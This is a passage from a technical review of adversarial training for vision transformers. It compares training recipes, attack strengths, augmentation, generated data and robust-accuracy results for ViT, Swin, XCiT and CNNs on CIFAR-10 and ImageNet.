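Training against FGSM instead of seven-step PGD cuts each update from eight forward and backward passes to two. Shao and colleagues therefore tried a fast FGSM-based method that its designers had adjusted to avoid a known failure, but the ViT's accuracy under PGD stayed at almost 0%.

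Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the single step it sees in training but stays vulnerable to other attacks. It can resist that step by, for instance, distorting its loss surface so that a step along the gradient at the clean image does little harm. The CNN that Gomes trained with FGSM is an example of catastrophic overfitting. Shao and colleagues guess that the fast method may not suit pre-trained models, but they did not test a ViT without pre-training.

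Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, still describe collapse as frequent in single-step training, but Bai and colleagues avoided it when they trained DeiT-S on ImageNet at 4/255 with one attack step per update. Running PGD on a few hundred held-out images after every epoch can reveal a collapse, because accuracy under PGD drops towards zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises.

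### A recipe that trains reliably

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, varied the ingredients of PGD training one at a time. Their recipe for CIFAR-10 comes to this:

1. Start from weights pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet images, and shrink the patch embedding to 4×4 pixels.
2. Attack each batch with ten PGD steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255.
3. Use random crops, flips, CutMix and Mixup, but not RandAugment.
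4. Train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a learning rate of 0.1, and clip the gradient.
5. Stop after 40 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 36 and 38.

Pre-training made the largest difference among runs that trained at all. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. Without it, ViT-B reached only about 30% robust accuracy even on its training images, so it was underfitting. Pre-training on the much larger ImageNet-21k worked no better than pre-training on ImageNet.

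Clipping limits the length of the gradient g of the weights to 1:

g ← g / max(1, ‖g‖₂)

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with and without it, and with two other changes.

| Setting | ViT-B | DeiT-S | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, no clipping | 10.00 | 10.00 | 44.90 |
| SGD, clipping | 48.33 | 47.26 | 45.28 |
| SGD, clipping, CutMix and Mixup | 49.06 | 47.40 | 46.89 |
| As above, but AdamW with a cyclic learning rate | 46.16 | – | 45.20 |
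| As above, but AdamW with a stepwise learning rate | 46.76 | – | 10.00 |

A model that gives every image the same label gets exactly 10% accuracy on ten equal classes. Mo and colleagues traced the collapse to exploding gradients at the very start of training. Gradient clipping had almost no effect on CNNs, and its 0.4-point benefit for Swin-B is too small to count, although Mo and colleagues call it notable.

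They describe clipping as almost necessary for ViTs. Shao and colleagues don't mention it when describing their training, yet their ViT-B/4 reached 47.6% with the same optimiser and initial learning rate. Details such as batch size or initial weights may therefore decide whether a run collapses. Clipping adds almost no computation, so it makes sense to use it anyway.

Doubling training to 80 epochs did not help ViT-B or Swin-B and may have hurt them slightly. A different recipe, discussed below, gains a great deal from longer training.

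Even with this recipe, the CNNs did better on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 reached 49.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.98% for the similar-sized Swin-Ti. A WideResNet-50-2 reached 51.33%, more than the larger ViT-B. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, Swin-Ti did better than ResNet-50, with 71.8% compared with 61.0%.

Mo and colleagues suspect that Swin's design doesn't suit small images, which is plausible given its layout. With 4×4 patches, a 32×32 image gives an 8×8 grid of tokens. Swin's three rounds of merging reduce this grid to 4×4, then 2×2, then a single token, so attention in the last stage would have no other tokens to relate it to.

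### Weaker attacks in the first epochs

Mo and colleagues also propose two ways of weakening the training attack at the start. The first, Attention Random Dropping, acts on the gradient that the attack follows. For a block with attention layer A and remaining part f, the gradient passes backwards through the factor

(∂f/∂z′) · (u · ∂A/∂z + 1)

where the 1 comes from the residual connection. The method sets u to 0 with probability p and to 1 otherwise, and p falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 5 to 20 epochs. The forward pass doesn't change.

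Perturbation Random Masking instead removes the perturbation from a randomly chosen fraction k of the patches before each attack step, and k falls from 1 to 0 in the same way.

Both methods start with a very weak attack. When p = 1 in a ViT with a class token, no gradient reaches the pixels, because the gradient would have to pass through attention, so the attack leaves its random starting noise unchanged. When k = 1, every step restarts from the clean image, so ten steps of 2/255 change a pixel by only 2/255, a quarter of the budget.

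| Accuracy under AutoAttack | Neither | Attention dropping | Perturbation masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 46.37 | 47.12 | 47.22 | 47.33 |
| ViT-B | 49.06 | 49.65 | 50.01 | 50.03 |
| DeiT-Ti | 43.62 | 45.45 | 45.68 | 45.99 |
| DeiT-S | 47.40 | 47.55 | 48.27 | 48.34 |
| Swin-Ti | 43.98 | 43.84 | 44.91 | 45.31 |
| Swin-S | 44.88 | 46.04 | 46.01 | 46.17 |
| Swin-B | 46.89 | 44.38 | 47.25 | 47.50 |
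| ConViT-B | 34.21 | 49.16 | 49.28 | 49.33 |

For ViT, DeiT and Swin, the two methods together add 0.6 to 2.4 points. Masking alone gives most of that gain, while dropping alone lowers Swin-B's score by 2.5 points. Mo and colleagues also chose the best of four warm-up lengths for each combination of model and method, which slightly favours the new methods. ConViT, a transformer whose attention layers imitate convolution, trained badly without them, and either method added about 15 points. The main benefit is probably a more stable start to training.

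The benefit may not depend on attention or patches. Debenedetti and colleagues also weaken the early attack, but they do so by raising ε gradually over the first ten epochs, which uses nothing specific to transformers. Mo and colleagues don't compare their methods with this simpler one.

Changing the loss can help as much as the two methods. DeiT-Ti reached 46.25% with TRADES alone, compared with 45.99% with both methods under ordinary PGD training. Adding both methods to TRADES raised it to 47.02%. TRADES came from work on CNNs and also works well on ViTs, but some newer methods don't. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) report in *MIMIR* that two leading ones, Generalist and DBAT, are a poor match for ViTs.

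### Twenty architectures with one recipe

In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 20 architectures the same way, for 100 epochs with PGD at 8/255, the AdamW optimiser and strong augmentation. They then attacked each model under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits on the perturbation δ. The ℓ2 limit was √(Σδᵢ²) ≤ 1.5. The ℓ1 limit was Σ|δᵢ| ≤ 40, enough to change 40 of an image's 3,072 values from black to full brightness. In the worst-case column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

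| Architecture | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | Worst case | Share of near-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet (CNN) | 23.5 | 45.81 | 15.11 | – |
| ResNet (CNN) | 23.5 | 45.40 | 14.32 | 0.15 |
| WideResNet (CNN) | 55.9 | 44.13 | 20.88 | 0.11 |
| VGG (CNN) | 14.7 | 41.66 | 25.32 | 0.12 |
| Swin | 27.4 | 41.31 | 25.04 | – |
| CoAtNet (hybrid) | 17.0 | 39.85 | 32.17 | 0.41 |
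| PVTv2 (transformer) | 12.4 | 38.18 | 33.54 | 0.63 |
| ViT | 9.8 | 38.00 | 29.24 | 0.65 |
| CvT (hybrid) | 19.5 | 33.67 | 8.76 | 0.21 |

All the models were trained for the ℓ∞ threat model, and the four best under it are CNNs. But most transformers lead when the attacker can also use the other two threat models. Anyone claiming that a defended transformer is robust therefore has to specify the threat model.

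The ℓ∞ ranking is a little unfair to ViT. It has less than half as many parameters as ResNet, and it reached only 86.7% clean accuracy after standard training, which suggests it had no pre-training. Mo and colleagues' pre-trained ViT-S scored 46.37% under AutoAttack, higher than any model in this comparison.

Liu and colleagues explain the worst-case results by weight sparsity, meaning that many weights are close to zero. They start from a known bound on how far the robustness of a linear classifier on new images can fall short of its robustness in training. The attack adds a term of the size

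ε Θ d^(1 − 1/p) / √n

where d is the number of inputs, n the number of training images and Θ a limit on the ℓp norm of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, d^(1 − 1/p) is about 55 when p = 2 and exactly 1 when p = 1. A limit on the ℓ1 norm favours sparse weights, so sparse models should generalise better.

The comparison favors p = 1, because keeping the ℓ1 norm below Θ is a much tighter restriction than keeping the ℓ2 norm below the same Θ. Sparser weights also do not always go with higher worst-case accuracy in the measurements. VGG has some of the densest weights and a worst-case accuracy of 25.32%, while CvT is sparser and has the lowest worst-case accuracy of all 20 models.

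### Rescaling attention during training

Jain and Dutta turned their attention-scaling attack into a training method. Every few epochs, they pause the usual updates, search for new scaling factors, and resume training with them. This is meant to keep the attention scores from growing so large that the training attack loses strength. Intervals of 5 to 40 epochs worked well, and the overhead was under 1%.

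The table covers six existing methods, and each cell gives accuracy without and then with attention scaling. All the runs used a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet, gradient clipping, and extra images generated by a diffusion model.

| Training method | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 59.12 / 58.12 | 53.14 / 56.61 |
| TRADES | 60.12 / 59.01 | 54.03 / 57.34 |
| Mo and colleagues | 60.03 / 58.46 | 55.03 / 56.79 |
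| TRADES with weight perturbation | 60.48 / 59.78 | 56.03 / 57.73 |

Accuracy rises under AutoAttack and falls under PGD-100 in every row, so someone who tested only with PGD would have rejected the method. For PGD training, the accuracy gap between the two attacks shrinks from 6.0 to 1.5 points.

The gain doesn't prove that numerical underflow was the original problem. Multiplying a block's attention scores by λ is the same as multiplying its query matrix by λ, so the method also trains the network to be robust to a particular change in its weights. The weight perturbation in the last row similarly trains against the worst small change to all the weights. This overlap might explain why attention scaling adds only 1.7 points there, half as much as it adds to PGD training.

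Jain and Dutta scored 55.03% with Mo and colleagues' method, five points higher than the best ViT-B result Mo and colleagues reported. This is most likely because Jain and Dutta used extra images and trained for 110 epochs instead of 40.

### Fifty million generated images

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, blame the earlier results on overfitting. They used much more generated data, adding 50 million images to CIFAR-10's 50,000. Another group had generated these images with a diffusion model called EDM.

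1. The model is a standard ViT with 2×2-pixel patches, so each image becomes 256 tokens instead of the 64 that 4×4 patches give.
2. Each batch holds 1,024 images, 80% generated and 20% real.
3. The loss is TRADES with ten attack steps and β = 3. The labels give up 40% of their weight to smoothing.
4. The optimiser is Lion, with a peak learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.5.
5. A running average of the weights smooths out the last updates, and the final checkpoint is the one tested.

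Lion updates each weight using only the sign of a running average of past gradients, much as FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, so a burst of very large gradients can't move the weights far. Gradient clipping serves the same purpose in Mo and colleagues' recipe.

The two papers disagree about SGD. Mo and colleagues found it better than AdamW, while Wu and colleagues report that ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with SGD, compared with 94.35% with Lion. But Wu and colleagues took the SGD learning rate from a recipe for WideResNets and mention neither pre-trained weights nor clipping, both of which Mo and colleagues found essential. Their result therefore shows only that SGD fails with those settings. Switching a WideResNet-28-10 from SGD to Lion raised its accuracy under AutoAttack only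 from 67.31% to 67.42%, so the optimiser alone does not explain the ViT's results.

To measure the effect of the generated images, Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on different mixes of original and generated images. They tested these models with 40-step PGD because AutoAttack was too slow, although the column in their table is labeled "AA".

| Share of generated images | Clean | PGD-40 |
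|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 0.1 | 88.89 | 62.63 |
| 0.2 | 91.28 | 66.73 |
| 0.5 | 93.28 | 71.29 |
| 0.8 | 94.17 | 73.52 |
| 0.9 | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 1.0 | 94.41 | 73.56 |

Training with a 0.9 share of generated images adds 16.9 points to robust accuracy and 17.2 to clean accuracy. Even a 0.1 share adds almost six points under PGD. Wu and colleagues take the peak at 0.9 as a sign that ViTs need more data than WideResNets, which do best at 0.8. But the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 is a quarter of a point from one run each, which can't support that conclusion. Training on generated images alone works just as well.

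The run without generated images reached 56.85% accuracy under PGD, apparently without pre-training, while Mo and colleagues' ViT-B fitted only 30% of its training images from scratch. Pre-training is therefore not necessary under every recipe. The patches, loss, optimiser and number of epochs all differ, so it's hard to say which change explains the different results. A thousand passes over the same 50,000 images may also have caused overfitting. If so, a shorter run would have scored higher and the benefit of generated data would be somewhat smaller.

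### Where the gain over WideResNets comes from

The largest model, ViT-L/2, reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack (one table in the paper gives 74.94%). The best earlier model in Wu and colleagues' main comparison, a modified WideResNet called RaWRN-70-16, reached 71.07% under AutoAttack. Every model below trained on the same 50 million images. The hours are estimates based on the training speeds Wu and colleagues report for their TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

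| Model | Parameters (millions) | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 | – |
| RaWRN-70-16 | 267 | 2,000 | 93.27 | 71.07 | – |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 | 2.6 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 | 8.5 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 | 7.9 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 | 43 |

The total gain of 3.90 points splits as

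3.90 = 0.24 + 0.86 + 2.80

Replacing RaWRN with ViT-B/2 and its training recipe adds 0.24 points, moving to the larger ViT adds another 0.86, and training five times as long adds the last 2.80, more than 70% of the total gain. With roughly equal compute, the small ViT trained for 6,000 epochs did slightly better than the large one trained for 2,000.

The hours are based on the assumption that an epoch is 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set. If an epoch were all 50 million generated images, the longest run would have taken almost five years. With 50,000-image epochs, ViT-L/2 would have seen each generated image only about eight times in 10,000 epochs. That would explain why longer training helped here but not for Mo and colleagues, who trained on the same 50,000 images 80 times.

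A fair test of the architecture would also train a WideResNet on the same images for 10,000 epochs. In the closest comparison, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a WideResNet-94-16 for 10,000 epochs with 300 million generated images of better quality and reached 73.71%. Wu and colleagues discuss this result but leave it out of their main table. It shows that CNNs also reach higher accuracy with long training and more data. The ViT leads this WideResNet by 1.26 points, close to ViT-L/2's 1.10-point lead over RaWRN at 2,000 epochs. Both comparisons are consistent with an advantage of about one point for the large ViT and its training recipe, though the advantage may be larger on equal data.

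ViT-B/2 has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy, beating RaWRN by 1.1 points with about a third of the parameters and the same number of epochs. Part of this advantage may come from β. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered ViT-B/2's clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.69% and 71.31%. Wu and colleagues compared these settings on the test set without holding back images for validation, which could partly explain the smallest differences in the table.

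They did not train a Swin, and none of these CIFAR-10 studies includes BEiT. The finding that ViTs can overtake WideResNets holds for the plain ViT with very small patches, but it is weak evidence about other vision transformers.

### Which paths an attack uses

Mo and colleagues weakened the training attack by blocking its gradient through attention. *Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (2026), which has almost the same title as Mao and colleagues' paper, blocks different gradient paths to find which ones an attack depends on. Its analysis suggests that the residual path, which carries each token's content from block to block, is a major source of information for the attacker.

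The same paper finds that the early layers of adversarially trained ViTs rely more on relations across the whole image than on local ones. It suggests that hybrids with convolution-like parts may therefore be a poor fit for adversarial training, and proposes training in two stages to reduce this conflict. It reports that two-stage training improves both robustness and generalisation across several ViT variants and training methods. ConViT's collapse in Mo and colleagues' experiments is consistent with such a conflict, but a gentler start was enough to bring ConViT-B level with ViT-B, so the conflict was not fundamental in that case.

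### When overfitting does no harm

Wu and colleagues treat overfitting as the ViT's main weakness on small datasets. But a network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data, which theorists call benign overfitting. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that a simplified ViT can do this under adversarial training.

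The model has one softmax attention layer followed by a fixed linear classifier. Each image has M patches. One holds a signal, either μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the class. The two signals are orthogonal and have the same length ‖μ‖. The other patches hold Gaussian noise that is orthogonal to both signals and has standard deviation σ in each of the d dimensions. The attacker can move every patch by a distance of up to τ. The signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), and N is the number of training images.

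The theorem distinguishes three ranges of τ. Here d_h is the length of the queries and keys.

- Up to about ‖μ‖/log d_h, attention learns to pick out the signal much as in standard training. Benign overfitting then requires N · SNR² to exceed some constant.
- Between that point and about ‖μ‖, the attack cancels what attention would learn. The weights stay nearly uniform and the model acts like a linear one. It needs a stronger signal or more data, and training takes M times as long.
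- From ‖μ‖ upwards, the attacker can erase the signal, and every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the first two ranges, the robust training loss falls as low as desired, and the robust test error is at most

exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

for some constant C. Substituting the definition of SNR simplifies this to exp(−C(‖μ‖ − τ)²/σ²). The attack has the same effect on the bound as shortening the signal by τ.

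CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the proof's assumptions. The proof requires the patch dimension d to be larger than N² times several other factors, where N is the number of training images. With 4×4 patches, d is 48, while N² for 50,000 images is 2.5 billion. Real images also don't keep their class information in a single patch, and ‖μ‖ can't be measured from them, so the advice to keep τ below ‖μ‖/log d_h doesn't provide a usable perturbation budget.

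In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the pattern seems to hold beyond the conditions of the proof. On synthetic data with d = 1,024 and at most 22 training samples, the boundary between low and high robust accuracy followed a constant value of N · SNR², although N² · d_h was about 60 times d at the largest sample size. They report similar boundaries on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet after adding noise to the images. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' result that more training images help, but it doesn't predict how many a real ViT needs at 8/255.

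## Adversarial training on ImageNet

ImageNet suits vision transformers better than CIFAR-10 does because it has about 25 times as many training images, and they are large enough for ordinary 16×16 patches. Results still depend heavily on the training recipe. At the usual perturbation budget of 4/255, published robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 28.81% to 53.50% for a plain ViT-B and from 37.91% to 56.16% for Swin-B. The two networks differ by less than ten points when trained with the same recipe.

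### Attack steps and cost

With k attack steps per update, a run requires roughly epochs × (k + 1) forward and backward passes over the dataset. Most groups use one to three steps on ImageNet, fewer than is usual on CIFAR-10.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained a ConvNeXt-T for 50 epochs and reached 46.4% robust accuracy with one attack step and 47.5% with two. In longer runs, a third step added 0.7 points for ConvNeXt-T and 0.14 for the larger ConvNeXt-B.

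Single-step adversarial training is riskier for large transformers. Debenedetti and colleagues used it to train the 104-million-parameter XCiT-L12. The model was more accurate than the smaller XCiT-M12 under PGD-10 (52.22% versus 51.50%) but less accurate under AutoAttack's APGD with cross-entropy (46.14% versus 47.58%), so testing only with PGD-10 would have favored the wrong model. Two-step training raised XCiT-L12's accuracy under the full AutoAttack from 43.78% to 47.60%. At 8/255, single-step training of XCiT-S12 caused label leaking, in which the network learns to infer the true class from the perturbation, and adding a second step fixed this.

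| Training runs | Epochs | Attack steps | Passes over the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 60 |
| Singh and colleagues, short | 50 | 2 | 150 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, most models | 110 | 1 | 220 |
| Singh and colleagues, long | 300 | 2 | 900 |
| Liu and colleagues | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |

These counts exclude any standard training that produced the initial weights. Even the 220 passes for XCiT-S12 took Debenedetti and colleagues 19.5 hours on 64 Google TPU v4 cores.

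Mo and colleagues trained for only ten epochs on ImageNet. Their two methods of weakening the training attack in the early epochs raised ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.81% to 34.62%, but Swin-B's only from 37.91% to 38.61%. On CIFAR-10, the same methods added about one point to ViT-B's accuracy. The most likely reason for ViT-B's larger gain on ImageNet is that ten epochs leave it little time to recover from a bad start, while Swin-B trains stably anyway. If so, the gain should shrink in a longer run, which they did not try.

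Mo and colleagues also point out that Swin-B's 38.61% exceeded the best result on RobustBench at the time, 38.14% for a WideResNet-50-2. This half-point lead is too small to establish an advantage for Swin. Swin-B improved more clearly on clean accuracy, with 74.36% compared with the WideResNet's 68.46%.

### The light recipe

Most vision transformers use DeiT's recipe for standard training, which includes Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and random erasing. When Debenedetti and colleagues used this recipe for adversarial training, XCiT-S12 reached 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, well below the 35.51% of Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with GELU. Debenedetti's group then looked for a better recipe by training 32 models, mostly the tiny XCiT-N12, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

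Removing all four augmentations raised the tiny model's accuracy under APGD from 35.38% to 39.22%, and its clean accuracy by about ten points. Used alone, CutMix lowered APGD accuracy the most, to 36.30%, while random erasing did not lower it. Raising ε gradually over the first 20 epochs had already added 4.4 points. With light augmentation, a weight decay of 0.5, ten times the usual value, gave 42.02%, and no other value tested exceeded 40.88%.

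The final recipe keeps only random cropping and resizing, horizontal flips and colour jitter. On the full dataset, Debenedetti and colleagues added its three parts to XCiT-S12 one after another:

| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT's recipe | 71.68 | 28.70 |
| ε rises over the first ten epochs | 71.98 | 29.36 |
| Light augmentation | 71.70 | 38.78 |
| Weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 72.34 | 41.78 |

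Light augmentation accounts for 9.42 of the 13.08 points, but the size of each step depends on the order in which the changes are made. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the large weight decay may help only because the augmentation is light. They also chose each checkpoint by its FGSM accuracy on the test set, which could raise all their results slightly.

The same recipe raised DeiT-S from 32.70% to 37.90%, which is 2.4 points higher than Bai and colleagues reached by increasing augmentation gradually. ConvNeXt-T, which had failed to train with heavy augmentation, reached 44.44%. PoolFormer-M12, a transformer variant with average pooling in place of attention, gained only 0.64 points and was too unstable to train with the larger weight decay.

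Unlike DeiT, XCiT computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches, and forms its patches with a series of small convolutions. It beats DeiT-S by 3.9 points under the light recipe but trails it by 4.0 under DeiT's own recipe. A reader who saw results for only one recipe would have attributed the difference to architecture.

The XCiT models look considerably more robust under PGD than under AutoAttack. XCiT-S12's accuracy was 49.16% under PGD-5 and 48.69% under PGD-100, so adding steps barely mattered, but it was only 41.78% under AutoAttack. (The PGD table's caption gives ε as 8/255, but accuracies this high must be for 4/255.) The gap probably comes mostly from AutoAttack's targeted loss. FAB and Square Attack fooled the model on only one of the images that survived both APGD attacks, so there is no sign that misleading gradients were protecting it.

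### Do stronger training attacks explain the gain?

Heavy augmentation barely changed XCiT-S12's clean accuracy on the full dataset, so it can't simply have made the images too hard to learn. Debenedetti and colleagues propose that it made the training attack less effective. They compare the loss after k steps with the loss after 200 steps, which they treat as the strongest attack available:

d_k = (L(x + δ_k) − L(x + δ₂₀₀)) / L(x + δ₂₀₀)

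If one step raises the loss to 1.8 and 200 steps raise it to 2.0, then d₁ is −0.1. The closer d₁ is to zero, the closer the one-step loss is to the 200-step loss.

Throughout training, a single attack step came closer to full strength on XCiT-S12 with the light recipe than with heavy augmentation. It was also more effective on XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt than on the ResNet-50 with GELU. The less robust networks therefore trained on examples further from the worst case.

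This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across a handful of networks. The measurements also come from networks in training mode, because a software bug affected attacks on TPUs. A direct test would train XCiT-S12 with the same heavy augmentation but more attack steps. If weak attacks were the problem, most of the lost robustness should return.

### When heavy augmentation helps

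In their ARES-Bench study, Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about augmentation. They trained Swin-S from random weights with a three-step attack and added techniques one at a time. RandAugment raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.7% to 49.7%, and Mixup raised it further to 54.9%. Label smoothing and averaging the weights over time brought it to 55.6%. The gain from Mixup is convincing, but the other gains are too small to interpret with only 1,000 test images. Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.1 lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, again the reverse of the light recipe.

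Singh and colleagues found that the initial weights matter too. They started adversarial training from networks with ordinary ImageNet training, which classify clean images well but have no robustness. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Change | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, random crops only, 50 epochs | 31.8 | 37.1 |
| Initial weights from standard training | 39.1 | 41.6 |
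| Heavy augmentation | 39.2 | 46.5 |
| 300 epochs | 44.0 | 48.6 |

Within 50 epochs, heavy augmentation added almost five points to ConvNeXt-T but nothing to ViT-S. Singh and colleagues conclude that ViTs need longer training to benefit from it. Their results are consistent with this but don't demonstrate it, because the table has no 300-epoch run with light augmentation. Longer training might have helped ViT-S just as much without heavy augmentation.

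These studies probably disagree because they used different training lengths and initial weights. Debenedetti and colleagues trained small networks from random weights for 110 epochs, and heavy augmentation made this already difficult training harder. Liu and colleagues trained for 300 epochs. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained a ViT-B/16 from scratch with two-step attacks, and Singh and colleagues list it at 53.50% after 300 epochs with heavy augmentation. The number of attack steps can't be the whole explanation, since the ConvNeXt-T that reached 46.4% was trained with single-step attacks and also used heavy augmentation.

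A Swin-B that another group trained without strong augmentation also fits this explanation. Debenedetti and colleagues list it at 47.42%, compared with 56.16% for Liu and colleagues' Swin-B. But the augmentation may not explain the whole gap, because Debenedetti and colleagues list the weaker model as trained for 300 epochs, while Singh and colleagues list what seems to be the same group's model at 90. Light augmentation is the safer choice for a short run from random weights, but heavy augmentation is worth trying with good initial weights or several hundred epochs.

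Good initial weights seem to save training time more than they raise the final result. Singh and colleagues' ViT-S reached 44.0% after 300 epochs from trained weights, and Liu and colleagues' ViT-S reached 43.7% from random ones, though on different test images. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k made Swin-B learn faster but raised its final result only from 57.3% to 57.4%. Initial weights from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, lowered ViT-B's result from 49.7% to 42.8%.

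None of these studies adversarially trained BEiT. The nearest evidence comes from SimMIM, which also pre-trains a network to fill in masked patches. Liu and colleagues' Swin-B reached 55.9% when training started from SimMIM weights, slightly less than when it started from random weights. This gives no reason to expect BEiT's pre-training to help, but undefended MAE and BEiT models differed so much that SimMIM's result may not apply to BEiT.

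### Replacing the patch embedding with convolutions

Singh and colleagues replaced ViT's patch embedding, a single matrix multiplication, with a convolutional stem of four layers. Each layer halves the width and height, so the grid shrinks from 224×224 to 14×14, which gives the same number of tokens as before. Layer normalisation and GELU follow every convolution. ConvNeXt starts from 4×4 patches, so its stem has only two such layers.

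They trained every network against ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 4/255 and also tested it against ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 2 and ℓ1 attacks with a limit of 75. Changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 would give an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1 and an ℓ1 norm of about 2,361. The unseen attacks therefore make a smaller total change, but they can concentrate it on a few pixels and change those by far more than four grey levels. Each cell gives accuracy with the patch embedding, then with the convolutional stem.

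| Model | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 300 epochs | 44.0 / 48.1 | 37.5 / 50.4 | 15.1 / 26.7 |
| ViT-B, 50 epochs | 50.0 / 52.6 | 52.1 / 54.4 | 33.1 / 31.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T, 300 epochs | 48.6 / 49.5 | 38.0 / 48.4 | 14.9 / 24.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, 50 epochs | 54.3 / 54.4 | 48.5 / 50.1 | 23.7 / 24.8 |

The stem clearly helps ViT under the ℓ∞ attack used in training but makes little difference to ConvNeXt. Its effect is most striking on unseen attacks, where both small networks gain about ten points or more. At base size, most of that benefit disappears, and ViT-B loses two points under ℓ1.

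The ViT-S comparison isn't quite fair. No public weights existed for the models with new stems, so Singh and colleagues gave those models another 100 epochs of standard training before adversarial training. Runs from random weights avoid this problem, and in those the stem still added 2.6 points to ViT-S under ℓ∞ and 3.7 under ℓ2. Some of the gain therefore comes from the stem itself, though perhaps not all four points.

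A model can also resist unseen attacks without a convolutional stem. Debenedetti and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T kept the ordinary patch embedding and scored 45.3% under ℓ2, 7.3 points more than Singh and colleagues' version with the same embedding, but 4.2 points less under ℓ∞. In Singh and colleagues' ablation, heavy augmentation lowered the plain ConvNeXt-T's ℓ2 accuracy from 42.4% to 38.1% while raising its ℓ∞ accuracy. Part of the stem's large benefit for ConvNeXt-T may therefore come from recovering accuracy lost to the augmentation.

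When both models use convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-B is slightly more robust than ViT-B under ℓ∞ attacks, but ViT-B is more robust under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. After 250 epochs of training, ViT-B reached a robust accuracy of 54.7% under ℓ∞, 56.3% under ℓ2 and 32.1% under ℓ1, compared with 56.1%, 49.1% and 23.3% for ConvNeXt-B.

### Swin, ViT and CNNs under similar training

Liu and colleagues provide the widest comparison that includes Swin. They trained all the networks below at ε = 4/255 with three attack steps of 2ε/3 each, and tested them at the same ε on 1,000 images.

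| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.0 | 44.5 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 72.4 | 54.6 | 49.6 | 46.7 |
| ViT-S | 70.7 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 43.7 |
| ViT-B | 74.7 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 77.3 | 60.3 | 56.9 | 54.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 56.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 63.9 | 61.7 | 60.1 |
| Swin-S | 76.6 | 61.5 | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Swin-B | 76.6 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
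| Swin-L | 79.7 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

The ten models rank in the same order under all three attacks, whereas the ranking of undefended models depended on the attack. The difference between PGD-100 and AutoAttack is also small, at 2.9 points for Swin-B, but PGD greatly overestimated the robustness of undefended Swin models. Adversarial training seems to remove most of whatever caused that overestimate.

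The FGSM figures are still uncertain. Another table in the study lists Swin-B at 73.4% under FGSM instead of 63.2%, though its other results are identical. For XCiT-L, Liu and colleagues report 55.7% under FGSM and 57.1% under PGD-100, although PGD should be the stronger attack. Debenedetti and colleagues measured 53.36% for that model under PGD-100, so the 57.1% is probably an error.

Swin is more fragile than ViT without a defence but much more robust after adversarial training. Liu and colleagues credit its combination of a hierarchy with self-attention, but the hierarchy is a more likely cause than attention. ConvNeXt, which has a similar hierarchy and no attention, comes within 0.5 to 2.2 points of Swin at every size, while ViT, which has attention but no hierarchy, does worse. The training recipe may also favour Swin, since Liu and colleagues tuned it on Swin-S. On RobustBench's 5,000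 images, Rebuffi and colleagues' plain ViT-B comes within 2.7 points of Swin-B, and Singh and colleagues' ViT-B with a new stem comes within 1.5.

### Larger budgets and larger inputs

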